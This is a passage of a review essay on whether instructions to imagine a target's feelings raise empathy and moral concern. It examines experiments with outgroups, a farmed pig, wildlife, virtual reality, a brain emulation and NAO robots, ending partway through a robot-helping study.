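### Whether imagining lowers concern for outgroups

One result suggests that perspective taking may not work on distant targets. In the 18 comparisons between instructions to imagine the target's feelings and no instructions, the effect was 0.36 lower (interval −0.68 to −0.05) when the researchers had deliberately presented the target as a member of another group. At face value, this means that imagining an outgroup member's feelings slightly reduces concern for them instead of increasing it.

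McAuliffe and colleagues think this result is probably a false positive, and they are likely right. They tested 19 relationships between study features and effect size, so about one should have been significant by chance. The result also weakened to −0.20 and was no longer significant when they counted all targets who merely happened to differ from the participants as outgroup members. In the 107 comparisons with stay-objective instructions, outgroup status made almost no difference (−0.03, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.15). If imagining worked so much worse for outgroups, the gap between imagining and staying objective should have shrunk too, unless staying objective lowered concern for outgroup members much more than for anyone else, and the data gave no sign that it did.

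### Why the extra effect is so small

McCullough's optimistic reading is that people take the perspective of someone in need so readily that they don't need to be told to. The pessimistic reading is that psychologists have relied for fifty years on a tool that does not increase empathy. The two are compatible, since people may already be fairly concerned without instructions, and a couple of sentences of instructions may be too weak to raise their concern even when it could rise.

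A later experiment used a milder need to leave more room for the instructions to increase empathy. After receiving either perspective-taking instructions or none, 303 college students read posts about experiences that were negative but not terrible. The instructions again had no effect on empathic concern or other empathic emotions, but students who received them were more likely to write the target a note. Perspective taking may change what people do without changing what they report feeling, or the students may have inferred from the instructions that the researchers were hoping for kindness.

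That ambiguity matters for moral attitudes because they are also self-reported. An instruction could improve reported attitudes without increasing concern, either by increasing overlap or by making participants think a caring answer is expected. So a near-zero effect on concern makes a large effect on attitudes less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Which comparison to use

The right comparison group depends on the question. A charity that wants to know whether to print an instruction above an article about a pig should compare the instruction with no instruction, because its readers would otherwise just read the article. A psychologist who wants to know whether concern for a pig changes attitudes to pigs needs two groups that differ in concern. Telling one group to stay objective is useful for this, provided detachment doesn't affect attitudes in some other way, such as by making people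 reason more carefully.

The comparisons also need very different sample sizes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in concern of 0.68, an experiment needs about 35 people in each group. For a difference of 0.45 it needs about 80, and for one of 0.08 about 2,500. None of the 18 comparisons between imagining and no instructions came close to 2,500 per group, and half had 125 participants or fewer in total. Small experiments are more likely to detect a difference when the comparison group is told to stay objective, which may be one reason researchers have favoured those instructions.

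An experiment with all three groups can answer both questions, but only if the sample is large enough to detect a small difference between the imagining group and the uninstructed group. With a smaller sample, the imagining group will tend to differ significantly from the stay-objective group but not from the uninstructed group, whether or not imagining has a small effect of its own.

### Two predictions for nonhuman targets

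Ladak and colleagues based their prediction on McAuliffe's suggestion that imagining another's perspective might increase concern more when people feel less to begin with. People probably have a weaker natural response to a pig or an emulation than to a human in distress, so their concern has more room to rise.

The premise looks reasonable. Without instructions, concern averaged 4.35 out of 7 for the pig and 3.95 for the emulation, compared with 5.67 for the person in the 2018 experiment, although the stories and participants also differed.

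It is less certain whether instructions can raise concern where it has more room to rise. The best support comes from several experiments cited by McAuliffe and colleagues, including their own from 2018, in which imagine-other instructions raised concern mainly among people low in agreeableness or in habitual concern for others. At least one other study did not fit this pattern.

Research on forgiveness offers a further hint. The *Reply to PCIRR Stage 2 decision letter #444*, a response to reviewers of a replication of a 1997 study, describes an experiment with high-empathy, low-empathy and control conditions. The high-empathy group was more forgiving than the control group by about 0.6 standard deviations, while the control and low-empathy groups did not differ. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, as one would expect if people feel little sympathy by default for someone who has wronged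 them. The comparison is loose, though, because forgiveness is not the same as empathic concern.

The lack of any extra benefit for human outgroups and the failure with mildly needy targets count against the prediction, but neither is decisive. A student with a minor problem gets less sympathy because the problem is minor, whereas a caged pig may get less because it is a pig. An instruction might increase sympathy for the pig without increasing it for the student.

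The opposite prediction is that a target can be too distant for the exercise to work. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of their paper, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis suggest that the benefit of instructions may rise and then fall as psychological distance increases. In their account, people need no prompting to feel for someone close to them, and prompting helps with a moderately distant target, such as a pig. But imagining the feelings of a very distant target may be so unnatural that the instruction fails. They proposed this curve after seeing their results and call it speculative, so those results can't be used to test it.

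Some independent evidence suggests that people avoid empathizing when it seems difficult. In *Choosing to Empathize with Animals*, Guerriero, Swim and colleagues (2022) let participants choose between an empathic and an objective perspective on 16 species. People chose empathy more often for animals they saw as competent, and perceived difficulty explained this preference. Participants in most experiments have no such choice, but they can still put in little effort when the task seems hard.

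An experiment can help distinguish the predictions by comparing people told to imagine the target's perspective, people told to stay objective, and people given no instructions. If concern has room to rise, imagining should increase it above the uninstructed level, and staying objective should lower it only a little because there is less concern to suppress. If the target is too distant, all three groups should report similarly low concern.

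### Checking that participants followed the instructions

That last pattern would also appear if participants had ignored the instructions, which is why experiments need a manipulation check. Ladak and colleagues asked participants to rate, on five-point scales, how much they had focused on the target's feelings and how objective they had stayed. They also asked how believable the article was and how hard the instruction was to follow. Believability matters more for an emulation than for a pig, because someone who finds the scenario absurd may not try to imagine it.

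A check fails when the groups give similar answers, and the level of those answers helps show why. If everyone reports focusing closely on the target's feelings, the comparison group was probably taking its perspective unprompted. If hardly anyone does, the perspective takers probably didn't follow the instruction. Either way, the experiment has not tested whether perspective taking changes attitudes, so a null result is weak evidence that it doesn't.

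A check can also fail for one instruction and not another. In the pig experiment, perspective takers reported focusing on the pig's feelings more than the other two groups did, but people told to stay objective did not report significantly more objectivity than uninstructed people. Ladak and colleagues think this may be because participants found staying objective harder than taking the pig's perspective.

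Passing a manipulation check is limited evidence that participants followed the instruction, because they can remember what it asked for and repeat it back whether or not they did it. Even if they did, their attitudes and behavior may not change. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated a 1986 experiment on helping a lonely stranger, this time with 280 undergraduates. The instructions changed the answers to the check questions mostly as expected but had no significant effect on helping.

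Many older studies used empathic concern to check whether participants had followed the instruction. This is a poor choice when the question is whether imagining produces concern, because a participant who imagined a pig's life in detail and felt nothing would be counted as not having followed it. It is better to ask participants separately what they did and what they felt.

Dropping participants who fail the check can bias the comparison, because those who report focusing on a pig's feelings when asked to are likely to have cared about pigs already. Removing the others from the perspective-taking group would make its attitudes look more favourable even if the instruction had no effect. It is safer to exclude participants who fail questions that only test whether they are reading carefully, especially if they answer these before they see their instructions, because the assigned condition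 then can't affect who fails.

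## Experiments on animals

In the farmed-pig experiment by Ladak and colleagues, participants who imagined the pig's feelings reported more empathic concern and felt closer to the pig than participants who stayed objective, but their attitudes toward pigs and other animals were not significantly better. Earlier experiments with whales, birds and polar bears had more encouraging results. But most of them measured attitudes toward the environment, and people can care about the environment without thinking that individual animals matter much.

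### How the pig experiment worked

Ladak and colleagues recruited 276 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded five who failed an attention check. The remaining 271 averaged 35 years old, and about half were women. The researchers chose a pig because people tend to have less moral concern for animals they think of as food. Before collecting data, they publicly registered their prediction that perspective takers would have better attitudes than either comparison group.

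Before reading the article about the pig's confinement and slaughter, 90 participants were told to imagine the pig's feelings, 92 were told to stay objective, and 89 received no guidance. Everyone then answered the same questions about their feelings and attitudes.

The researchers measured attitudes toward three groups, each broader than the last. For farmed pigs and farmed animals in general, they used a single question each, which asked how much moral concern the participant had, from 1 ("none at all") to 7 ("a great deal"). Participants also rated their concern for dogs, family, other people, trees and rocks, so the researchers could check whether the exercise had increased concern for everything.

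To measure attitudes toward animals as a whole, the researchers used the speciesism scale developed by Caviola, Everett and Faber. Participants rate their agreement with six statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the scoring of one statement and averaged all six, so a higher score means more speciesism.

These questions measure different attitudes. Someone could finish the article wanting much better conditions for pigs and still believe that animals count for less than humans. People's scores on the speciesism scale are also hard to change with a few minutes' reading, given how little they changed over four weeks in Caviola's data. Answers to a single question about pigs may be easier to shift, but one answer is usually a noisier measure than an average of six.

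Participants hardly distinguished farmed pigs from farmed animals. The correlation between the two answers was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so the second question adds little to the first. The speciesism scores were more distinct and had a correlation of −0.62 with each of the other two measures.

### Whether the instructions worked

Perspective takers rated their focus on the pig's feelings at an average of 4.17 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.44 for the uninstructed group and 2.73 for the objective group. All three differences were significant.

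The uninstructed readers were almost exactly halfway between the other two groups. Unlike uninstructed participants in the experiments with human victims, they apparently did not fully take the target's perspective without being told to, so the instruction could still have an effect.

The instruction to stay objective worked less well. Self-rated objectivity was 3.64 in the objective group, 3.23 in the uninstructed group and 3.02 among the perspective takers, and only the difference between the objective group and the perspective takers was significant. Participants found the article believable, rating it 4.32 out of 5.

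### What changed and what did not

The table below gives each group's average. The last two columns give the standardised effect of perspective taking against each comparison group, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. A positive number means perspective takers showed more concern, more closeness or less speciesism.

| | Perspective taking | No instructions | Stay objective | Effect vs no instructions (d) | Effect vs stay objective (d) |
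|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.03 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Self-other overlap | 3.86 | 3.35 | 2.93 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Moral concern for farmed animals | 5.13 | 4.89 | 5.00 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Speciesism (lower is better) | 2.98 | 3.27 | 2.86 | 0.21 | −0.10 |

Ladak and colleagues used an analysis of variance to test whether the three averages on each attitude measure differed by more than chance. The resulting F value compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and is around 1 when the instructions make no difference. For moral concern about farmed pigs, F(2, 268) was 1.53, with p = .219. This means that if the instructions had no effect, averages at least this far apart would turn up about 22 per cent of the time. Psychologists usually call a result significant when that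 figure is below 5 per cent. The differences in concern for farmed animals (F = 0.61, p = .542) and in speciesism (F = 2.35, p = .097) weren't significant either.

The effects on feelings were larger. Perspective takers reported about half a standard deviation more empathic concern than the objective group. This gap was somewhat smaller than the one McAuliffe and colleagues found for human targets. Detachment accounted for most of the gap for human targets, but with the pig, imagining its perspective raised concern by 0.28 standard deviations and detachment lowered it by 0.23.

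The difference between groups was 0.28 for a pig and 0.08 for humans, as one would expect if people's concern for a pig has more room to rise. This is the experiment's best evidence for that prediction, but it is weak. With groups of this size, a difference of 0.28 falls just short of significance, and the true difference could easily be as low as the 0.08 found for humans.

The increase in self-other overlap is more surprising, because Myers and colleagues found less overlap with imagine-other instructions than with imagine-self ones. However, the increase over the uninstructed group was only just significant. As expected from imagine-other wording, the instruction did not increase personal distress.

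Judging by the averages, attitudes didn't depend only on empathic concern and overlap. The objective group had the lowest averages on both, but the uninstructed group had the worst attitudes on all three measures. The objective group even had the lowest speciesism score, slightly below that of the perspective takers.

The largest difference on any attitude measure was between the two comparison groups. The group told to stay objective scored 0.32 standard deviations lower on speciesism than the uninstructed group, and a test of that difference alone would give a p-value of about .03. But three measures and three pairs of groups make nine such comparisons, so one result like this is not very surprising, and it would be premature to conclude that detachment makes people less speciesist. The choice of comparison group still matters, because perspective taking looks mildly helpful on every measure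 when compared with no instructions but close to useless when compared with the usual instructions to stay objective.

The effects on attitudes compared with no instructions (0.26, 0.16 and 0.21) are also about as large as the average effect of 0.19 for human groups. They are not statistically significant, but they give no reason to think that perspective taking works worse for pigs than for people.

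Ladak and colleagues report these effects on a different scale from the table. They give the difference in concern for pigs between the uninstructed group and the perspective takers as −0.12 (p = .082), which is the same result as the 0.26 in the table. Their number is negative because it describes the uninstructed group relative to the perspective takers. It is about half the size, and is not a d, because they standardised the variable that records which group a person was in as well as the attitude score.

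### Whether animals had been studied before

The 1981 whale experiment contradicts Ladak and colleagues' claim that nobody had studied animals in this way. So do at least some of the experiments they cite as being about "the environment as a whole", because participants in those experiments took the perspective of an individual animal.

Shelton and Rogers (1981), in *Fear-Arousing and Empathy-Arousing Appeals to Help*, showed 118 students films of industrial whaling and of an environmental organisation saving whales from whalers. They varied how gruesome the films were, how much empathy they encouraged and how effective the rescue seemed.

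Empathy strengthened students' intentions to help whales, and these intentions are clearly an attitude toward animals. But the experiment had only about fifteen students in each of its eight combinations of conditions, and a person can want to save an endangered species without thinking that an individual whale has a claim to moral concern.

Later researchers mostly asked about nature. In an experiment by Schultz (2000), people who took the perspective of an animal harmed by pollution expressed more biospheric concern than people who remained objective. Biospheric concern is worry about environmental damage for nature's sake rather than for oneself or other people, so it includes animals but is not specifically about them. Ryan, Billet and Weary (2026), in *Facilitating perspective-taking with animals in human decision-making*, also cite Sevillano and colleagues (2007) as evidence that vivid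 images can promote this concern.

In *The Effect of Empathy in Proenvironmental Attitudes and Behaviors*, Berenguer (2007) showed participants either a bird or a tree that had come to harm, under conditions designed to produce high or low empathy. Participants in the high-empathy condition had better attitudes toward the bird or tree and toward nature as a whole, and they recommended giving more money to an environmental protection association. A statistical model of the results suggested that empathy for the bird or tree led to the wider attitudes. Batson proposed a similar effect for people, in which empathy for one person improves attitudes toward that person's group, but the step from one bird or tree to nature as a whole is larger.

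The tree makes the result harder to interpret, because few people believe that a tree has feelings. The instruction may work even when people don't believe that the target has a mind, or participants may have understood that the researcher wanted them to care about nature and responded accordingly.

*The Effect of Empathy in Environmental Moral Reasoning* (Berenguer, 2010) reports a second experiment by Berenguer, in which 100 psychology students in Madrid saw a fictitious news story for 70 seconds. The victim was a young man for half of them and a vulture for the other half, but the story was otherwise identical. Within each half, some students were told to imagine how the victim felt and the others were told to stay objective. Another 26 students saw no story and got no instructions.

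All the students then considered four dilemmas, such as whether a herder should graze more cattle on common land or whether someone should cut firewood in a protected forest. They said what the person should do and listed up to ten reasons. Berenguer sorted the reasons by whether they appealed to human interests, to nature for its own sake or to something else, such as keeping an agreement.

Students who had imagined the vulture's feelings gave an average of 4.87 reasons that appealed to nature for its own sake, compared with 2.87 for students who had read about the vulture objectively and 2.69 for those who had seen no story. When the victim was the young man, imagining his feelings instead increased the number of reasons about human interests (4.76, compared with 3.52 and 2.54). Because the extra reasons matched the victim, the effect can't be explained only by students becoming more talkative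 or kinder in general.

The group that read no story gave about as many reasons on behalf of nature as the students who read about the vulture objectively, so staying objective had not pushed those students below their starting point. McAuliffe's criticism calls for a neutral group that reads about the vulture without instructions. The experiment had no such group, so it can't show how much effect the story would have had by itself.

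Students in Berenguer's study also found it easier to imagine the young man's feelings than the vulture's (5.78 against 4.68 on a nine-point scale, averaged over both instructions), yet they reported no less empathic concern for the vulture. This is mildly encouraging for other animals because it suggests that people can sympathise with an animal whose experience they struggle to imagine.

However, the experiment changed how students argued but not what they chose. About 86 per cent of all responses favoured protecting the environment, which left little room for an increase. The effects were also suspiciously large. Reasons on behalf of nature increased by roughly one and a half standard deviations, if the figures that the paper prints as standard deviations are really standard errors, as their small size implies. That is about eight times the human average, after 70 seconds of reading and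 with about 25 students in each group, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

*Portraying the Perils to Polar Bears* (Swim and Bloodhart, 2015) is the wildlife experiment most like the one on pigs. In an online survey, 241 American adults saw polar bears harmed by climate change and took either an empathic or an objective view of them. The empathic view led participants to donate money to environmental activist groups, whether or not they considered themselves environmentalists. Swim and Bloodhart found no benefit from taking an objective view and no sign that pictures of suffering bears put people off.

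The two online experiments had very different results, although they used similar numbers of American adults and the same contrast between imagining and staying objective. One possible reason is that they involved different animals. Guerriero and colleagues found that people are more willing to empathise with some species than with others, and polar bears appear on many campaign posters. Another is that someone who feels sorry for a pig may have to reconsider eating pork, while someone who feels sorry for a polar bear can make a donation and change nothing else. The outcomes also differ, because people can give money to a climate group without holding any view about the moral standing of bears.

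The table below sets out what each experiment compared and measured.

| Experiment | Target | Comparison group | Main outcome | Attitudes to the animals themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelton and Rogers | Whales | Low empathy | Intentions to help whales | Yes |
| Schultz | Animal harmed by pollution | Stay objective | Concern for the biosphere | Only as part of nature |
| Berenguer, 2007 | Bird or tree | Low empathy | Attitudes, recommended funding | Yes, with attitudes to nature |
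| Berenguer, 2010 | Vulture or young man | Stay objective, and a group with no story | Reasons given in environmental dilemmas | No |
| Swim and Bloodhart | Polar bears | Objective view | Donations to environmental groups | No |
| Ladak and colleagues | Farmed pig | Stay objective, and the same article with no instructions | Moral concern, speciesism | Yes |

The low-empathy group in the whale experiment may have been close to neutral, because Berenguer describes it as simply not receiving the instructions to take the whales' perspective. In the other earlier experiments, detachment could partly explain a difference between the groups.

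The claim that animals were unstudied is wrong as stated, but a narrower version is more defensible. The pig experiment measured views on the moral standing of animals that people eat, and its comparison group read the same article without guidance. None of the wildlife experiments combined these two features.

### Virtual reality

Virtual reality places participants inside an animal's body, which leaves them less to imagine than a written instruction does. *Experiencing Nature* (Ahn, Bostick and colleagues, 2016) reports three such experiments with 228 participants in total. According to MIT Technology Review's *To Save the Planet, First Put On a VR Headset* (2016), some participants became a cow that handlers herded into a truck with a virtual cattle prod, and others became a piece of coral.

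Participants who inhabited the animal's body felt more connected to nature than those who watched the experience on video. The greater connection went along with a stronger sense that environmental risks were imminent and with more involvement with nature, which persisted for a week. Follow-ups of even a week are unusual in this field. Ahn and colleagues describe the effects as small to moderate.

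The comparison with video is fairly strict because both groups encountered the same events, so the difference between them shows what inhabiting the body adds. A comparison with people who had seen nothing might have shown a larger effect.

The experiments don't show that people who embodied a cow in virtual reality came to think better of cows. The reported outcomes concern nature, and a beef cow on its way to slaughter is not a typical example of nature. The results for humans give another reason for doubt. In Buonaiuto's data, computer avatars made people feel closer to another group without improving their attitudes toward it, and feeling connected to nature is similar to feeling close to a group. Virtual reality is also more like an imagine-self instruction than an imagine-other one, because a participant who feels a prod in the ribs learns how a human would experience it and may not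 think about the cow.

### Stories without instructions

Fiction can describe an animal's suffering in detail without instructing readers to imagine anything. In *Literary Fiction Influences Attitudes Toward Animal Welfare*, Małecki, Pawłowski and Sorokowski (2016) had 921 people read a short scene from an unpublished novel in which someone physically abuses an animal. Another 912 people read a passage of similar length unrelated to animals. Those who read the abuse scene then showed more concern for animal welfare than the others.

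The sample was large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.13 standard deviations. Małecki and colleagues hid their seven questions about animal welfare among many others, which makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers hope to find. Participants in the pig experiment who were told to feel the full impact of a pig's suffering could probably guess, because they were asked right afterwards to rate their concern for farmed pigs.

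The benefit of the story doesn't conflict with the result of the pig experiment, because everyone in that experiment read the same article and only the instructions differed. The article may have improved attitudes in all three groups.

This suggests that a charity's choice of story may matter more than the instruction printed above it. That is a guess, because the two experiments used different texts, participants and questions. A single experiment that varied both the story and the instruction would be a proper test.

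### What people find hard about taking a cow's perspective

Ratings on a seven-point scale reveal little about what participants do when asked to imagine an animal's feelings, so Ryan and colleagues listened to people try. They recruited 51 psychology students at the University of British Columbia, all but two of them omnivores, and held 12 online focus groups about separating dairy calves from their mothers soon after birth.

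Half the groups heard a short description of the practice, taken from Canada's code for the care of dairy cattle. The other half watched 22 minutes of *Cow*, Andrea Arnold's documentary about a dairy cow called Luma. The camera stays low and close to the animals, and the film has no narration. All the students then discussed the practice and whether they could take the perspective of the cow and the calf.

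Every group recognised the bond between mother and calf and thought breaking it would cause distress. The students who had watched the film went into more detail. They discussed Luma's calls, or how she stood apart while the other cows ate, which one student took as a sign of grief. They also reported stronger reactions, using words such as "disturbed" and "brutal", while students who had only heard the description tended to say it was sad.

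The difference can't be attributed to the film alone, because the facilitator also asked the film groups to consider the experience from the animals' point of view as they watched. The description groups got no such request beforehand. Twenty-two minutes of footage also gives people more to talk about than a paragraph does. Ryan and colleagues say they used two formats to get a wider range of responses, not to compare them.

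The difficulties students described are probably the most useful part of the study for anyone writing perspective-taking instructions. They came up in four of the six groups in each format. Some students felt they knew too little about cows to begin. One was unsure how to imagine the experience and wondered whether to picture the cow as a human. Others worried about projecting their own feelings onto the animal, or said that people could never fully understand another species.

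A few students doubted that there was much of a perspective to take. One attributed Luma's behaviour to maternal instinct and thought that she would soon carry on without feeling anything. Another argued that cows who had never known anything better might be quite content. Most of these remarks came from a single group, in which one person seemed to sway the rest, so they are weak evidence of how common such doubts are. They resemble the reasons people give for thinking that meat animals have simpler minds, which Ryan and colleagues suggest may be a way of avoiding discomfort, though the students may simply have believed what they said.

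Many of the students who took the cow's perspective seem to have put themselves in her place. They imagined losing their own parents, or spoke of standing in the cow's shoes "from a human perspective". The facilitator, however, had asked about the animals' perspectives, which is closer to an imagine-other instruction. If participants in the pig experiment did the same as these students, the distinction between imagine-self and imagine-other instructions may partly disappear when the target is an animal. People may only be able to draw on their knowledge of what it is like to be a person in trouble.

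Similar caution applies to the students' distress. Ryan and colleagues suggest that distress can overwhelm people and prevent them from engaging with an animal's perspective, citing the pig experiment. But Ladak and colleagues found that their instruction didn't affect personal distress. Distress may well be a problem with 22 minutes of close-up film, but there is no evidence that the article about the pig caused the same problem.

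Ryan and colleagues originally wanted to learn whether students would support or oppose separating cows and calves, but most of the students were reluctant to decide. They wanted to know more about the science, find out whether they had interpreted the animals correctly, and hear from other people with a stake in the matter. The researchers suggest that the students may have been avoiding a conflict between their discomfort and their own milk drinking, or that imagining the animals' lives may have made the decision seem more serious, so that they wanted more evidence first. The study had no comparison group that discussed the practice without being asked about the animals' perspectives, so it isn't clear that perspective taking caused the hesitation. If it did, a survey could easily miss the effect, because someone who feels more for the cow but is less sure what to think may give the same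 answer as before.

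## Experiments on robots and other artificial entities

Asking people to imagine an emulation's feelings seems to improve their moral attitudes even less than asking them to imagine a pig's. Participants in the emulation experiment reported almost exactly the same moral concern for emulations whichever instructions they received. Two experiments in which people wrote about a robot's day also found no benefit from taking the robot's perspective. Other exercises, such as imagining helping a robot or reading a short story about one, have had more success, but these exercises are not quite perspective taking, and most of the experiments were small.

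### The emulation experiment

Ladak and colleagues recruited 273 Americans through Prolific, none of whom failed the attention checks. Their average age was 36, and just over half were women. All participants first read about a future in which people use emulations, or copied human minds, as workers. They then read an article about one emulation that humans had made to work in a factory. It described the unpleasant conditions, their effect on the emulation's mind and its eventual shutdown when it became obsolete. The story closely follows the pig's, moving from bad conditions to psychological harm and then to death or something like it.

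The instructions also matched those in the pig experiment. The researchers asked 91 participants to imagine the emulation's feelings and 89 to stay objective, and gave the other 93 no guidance.

On a five-point scale, perspective takers rated their focus on the emulation's feelings at 3.80, uninstructed readers at 3.40 and the objective group at 2.71. All three differences were significant. Uninstructed readers focused on the emulation's feelings about as much as other uninstructed readers did on the pig's (3.40 and 3.44), but the instruction to imagine increased focus by only 0.40 points for the emulation, compared with 0.73 for the pig.

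The instruction to stay objective again had a weaker effect than the instruction to take perspective. The objective group rated its objectivity at 3.72, which was significantly higher than the uninstructed group's rating (3.33) but not significantly higher than the perspective takers' (3.39).

Participants also found the article hard to believe, rating it 2.51 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the article about the pig. Ladak and colleagues consider this unsurprising for a hypothetical scenario. Disbelief could have weakened the exercise, but it doesn't rule out sympathy. Readers of novels feel sorry for characters they know are invented, and the fictional scene of animal abuse that Małecki and colleagues used improved attitudes to animal welfare. A reader could also give the article a low rating because the technology seems far off, but still accept that such a worker would suffer if it existed.

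### What the instructions changed

The table gives each group's average and the standardised effects, which are calculated in the same way as for the pig. Positive effects again favour perspective taking. Substratism is the counterpart of speciesism for artificial minds.

| | Perspective taking | No instructions | Stay objective | Effect vs no instructions (d) | Effect vs stay objective (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
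| Empathic concern | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Self-other overlap | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Substratism (lower is better) | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The three averages for moral concern are within a tenth of a point of each other on a 1-to-7 scale. Chance alone would usually produce larger differences, F(2, 270) = 0.10, p = .908.

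The estimate of −0.05 is still imprecise, with an interval from about −0.34 to 0.24 whichever comparison group one uses. The interval excludes an effect as large as Batson and colleagues found with Julie (0.46), but not the human average of 0.19. The two experiments also can't show that perspective taking works less well for emulations than for pigs. Compared with no instructions, the estimated effect on moral concern was 0.26 for pigs and −0.05 for emulations, and a difference of 0.31 between experiments this small could easily be due to chance.

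Moral concern averaged about 4, which is quite high for an entity that doesn't exist but is only the middle of the scale. Opinions also varied more than they did about pigs. A lack of room for concern to increase therefore doesn't explain the result.

The instructions had more effect on feelings, mainly because telling readers to stay detached lowered them. Perspective takers reported 0.36 standard deviations more empathic concern than the objective group but only 0.14 more than uninstructed readers. For self-other overlap, the gap between perspective takers and the objective group was almost entirely due to the objective group's lower scores. In Ladak and colleagues' statistical models, the higher concern and overlap had some benefit, but the groups' overall attitudes were still the same.

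The overlap scores fit poorly with the prediction that people should feel closer to an emulation than to a pig because it shares more of their traits. Uninstructed readers reported less overlap with the emulation (3.05) than others did with the pig (3.35). Perhaps the circles measure something more like affection than resemblance, or perhaps participants never really thought of the emulation as human.

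### Measuring substratism

Ladak and colleagues define substratism as prejudice against an entity because of the substrate, or material, in which its mind exists. To measure it, they took the six statements of the speciesism scale and replaced animals with "artificial beings", a term they defined earlier in the survey. One statement reads "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". The scoring is the same, so a higher score means more substratism.

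Perspective takers scored slightly lower than the other two groups, but the differences were not significant (F(2, 270) = 0.55, p = .575). All three averages were close to the midpoint and about a point higher than the speciesism scores in the pig experiment.

The six answers agreed well with one another (a reliability of .92, where 1 is perfect), and people with higher scores reported less moral concern for emulations. It is less clear that the scale measures prejudice. Someone who agrees that artificial beings count for less may be discounting any mind that runs on a computer, which is substratism. But they may instead doubt that a computer can feel, and would change their answer if convinced otherwise. The speciesism scale has less of this problem, because few people doubt that pigs feel pain. Ladak and colleagues say the scale for substratism needs more development.

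The distinction matters for perspective taking because an exercise that made people care more about minds they already believed in would have little effect on the second person, who first needs a reason to think the entity has a mind.

### What an emulation can stand in for

An emulation is an unusual artificial entity because it copies a particular human brain. A reader who accepts that premise has fairly good reason to think the emulation would be miserable in a job that would make a human miserable. A chatbot produces its replies quite differently, and a household robot may have little more than software for moving about and answering simple questions, so it is doubtful that either has a perspective to take.

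In one respect, this makes the emulation the easiest artificial target. If imagining the feelings of a copied human mind doesn't improve attitudes, imagining those of a vacuum cleaner probably won't. But the emulation is also the most hypothetical target, since nobody has met one, and the exercise may have failed for that reason. If disbelief caused the null result, it would be weak evidence about chatbots, which people use and can question. The experiment therefore doesn't do much to show whether perspective taking improves attitudes toward existing machines.

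It is also uncertain how far feelings about an emulation should extend to artificial beings in general. A person could decide that copied humans deserve protection without changing their view of any other machine.

### A day in a robot's life

Two experiments have tested perspective taking with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Both used the essay exercise that Galinsky and Moskowitz had used with a photograph of an elderly man.

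In *Diversity Training With Robots*, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2022) showed 55 people in Germany a picture of the robot NAO and asked them to write about its everyday life. They asked 18 participants to put themselves in the robot's position and 20 to avoid stereotypes about robots, and gave the other 17 no further guidance. Participants answered questions about robots before and after writing.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that perspective taking "backfires" is stronger than the results support. Perspective takers were, if anything, slightly less anxious about robots than unguided writers, averaging 3.53 out of 7 compared with 3.63. The evidence for a backfire comes from changes over time. Anxiety rose slightly among perspective takers and fell in the other groups, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .055) and weakened when the researchers controlled for other characteristics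 (p = .084).

The people who suppressed their stereotypes had the lowest average anxiety (2.71), and Wullenkord and Eyssel recommend that approach instead. However, these averages appear to combine answers from before and after the essay, so part of the gap may have existed before people wrote it.

Some of the essays suggest why writing as a robot might not help. One described an owner who lost interest within minutes, switched the robot off and put it back in a dark corner. Wullenkord and Eyssel suggest that taking a robot's position may make people feel like objects and resent robots for that unpleasant feeling. Perspective takers' essays were somewhat gloomier on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

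In *Exploratory Investigation of the Effects of Perspective Taking and Awareness of Vulnerability*, Ikeda (2024) ran a much larger version online in Japan, with 360 participants averaging 51 years old. They had five and a half minutes to describe a day in the life of the robot NAO, assuming it could talk and do simple chores. One group wrote as if they were the robot. Another was told that the robot was fragile and couldn't be restored after severe damage. A third group got both treatments and a fourth got neither. After some simple sums, everyone rated their anxiety about robots, how much mind they attributed to robots and how familiar or friendly the robot seemed.

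None of the three measures differed significantly between groups:

| | Neither instruction | Perspective taking | Fragility | Both | Test of any difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.52 | p = .720 |
| Mind attribution (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 3.55 | 3.45 | 3.36 | p = .624 |
| Familiarity (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.37 | 4.46 | 4.26 | p = .433 |

Because half the participants took the robot's perspective, the four groups can be combined for a more precise estimate. If the groups were about the same size, perspective taking raised anxiety by 0.09 standard deviations, left mind attribution unchanged and lowered familiarity by 0.04. The intervals make a benefit above 0.2 standard deviations unlikely on any of the three measures.

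Ikeda concludes that perspective taking may be less effective for robots than for people, but this depends on which human result is used for comparison. In Buonaiuto's data, writing tasks about human groups had an average effect of 0.34, which Ikeda's results exclude. However, Ikeda's participants wrote as if they were the robot, which is an imagine-self instruction. Such instructions had an average effect of only 0.07 for human groups, which is consistent with Ikeda's results.

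It is also hard to tell how thoroughly participants adopted the robot's viewpoint. Researchers often check this by counting uses of "I", but Japanese speakers tend to omit the subject. Ikeda instead looked at which words were typical of each group's essays. For the perspective takers, these included "master" and "human", as one would expect from people writing as a household robot, though Ikeda accepts that this is weak evidence.

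Neither experiment measured moral concern or gave the robot anything to suffer from. Batson's account of attitude change begins with empathic concern, and a robot that cleans the house and prepares for the next day gives people little reason to feel it, even if the robot is breakable. The experiments suggest that perspective taking doesn't make robots more appealing, but they are weaker evidence that it can't make people care how robots are treated.

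### Imagining helping a robot

Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, measured moral attitudes and found some improvement. Their 129 participants, mostly Japanese students, read about a relative's humanlike housework robot that had broken down. In two versions of the story, "you" either repaired the robot or merely moved it to the next room. In the other two, the relative did one or the other while "you" watched.

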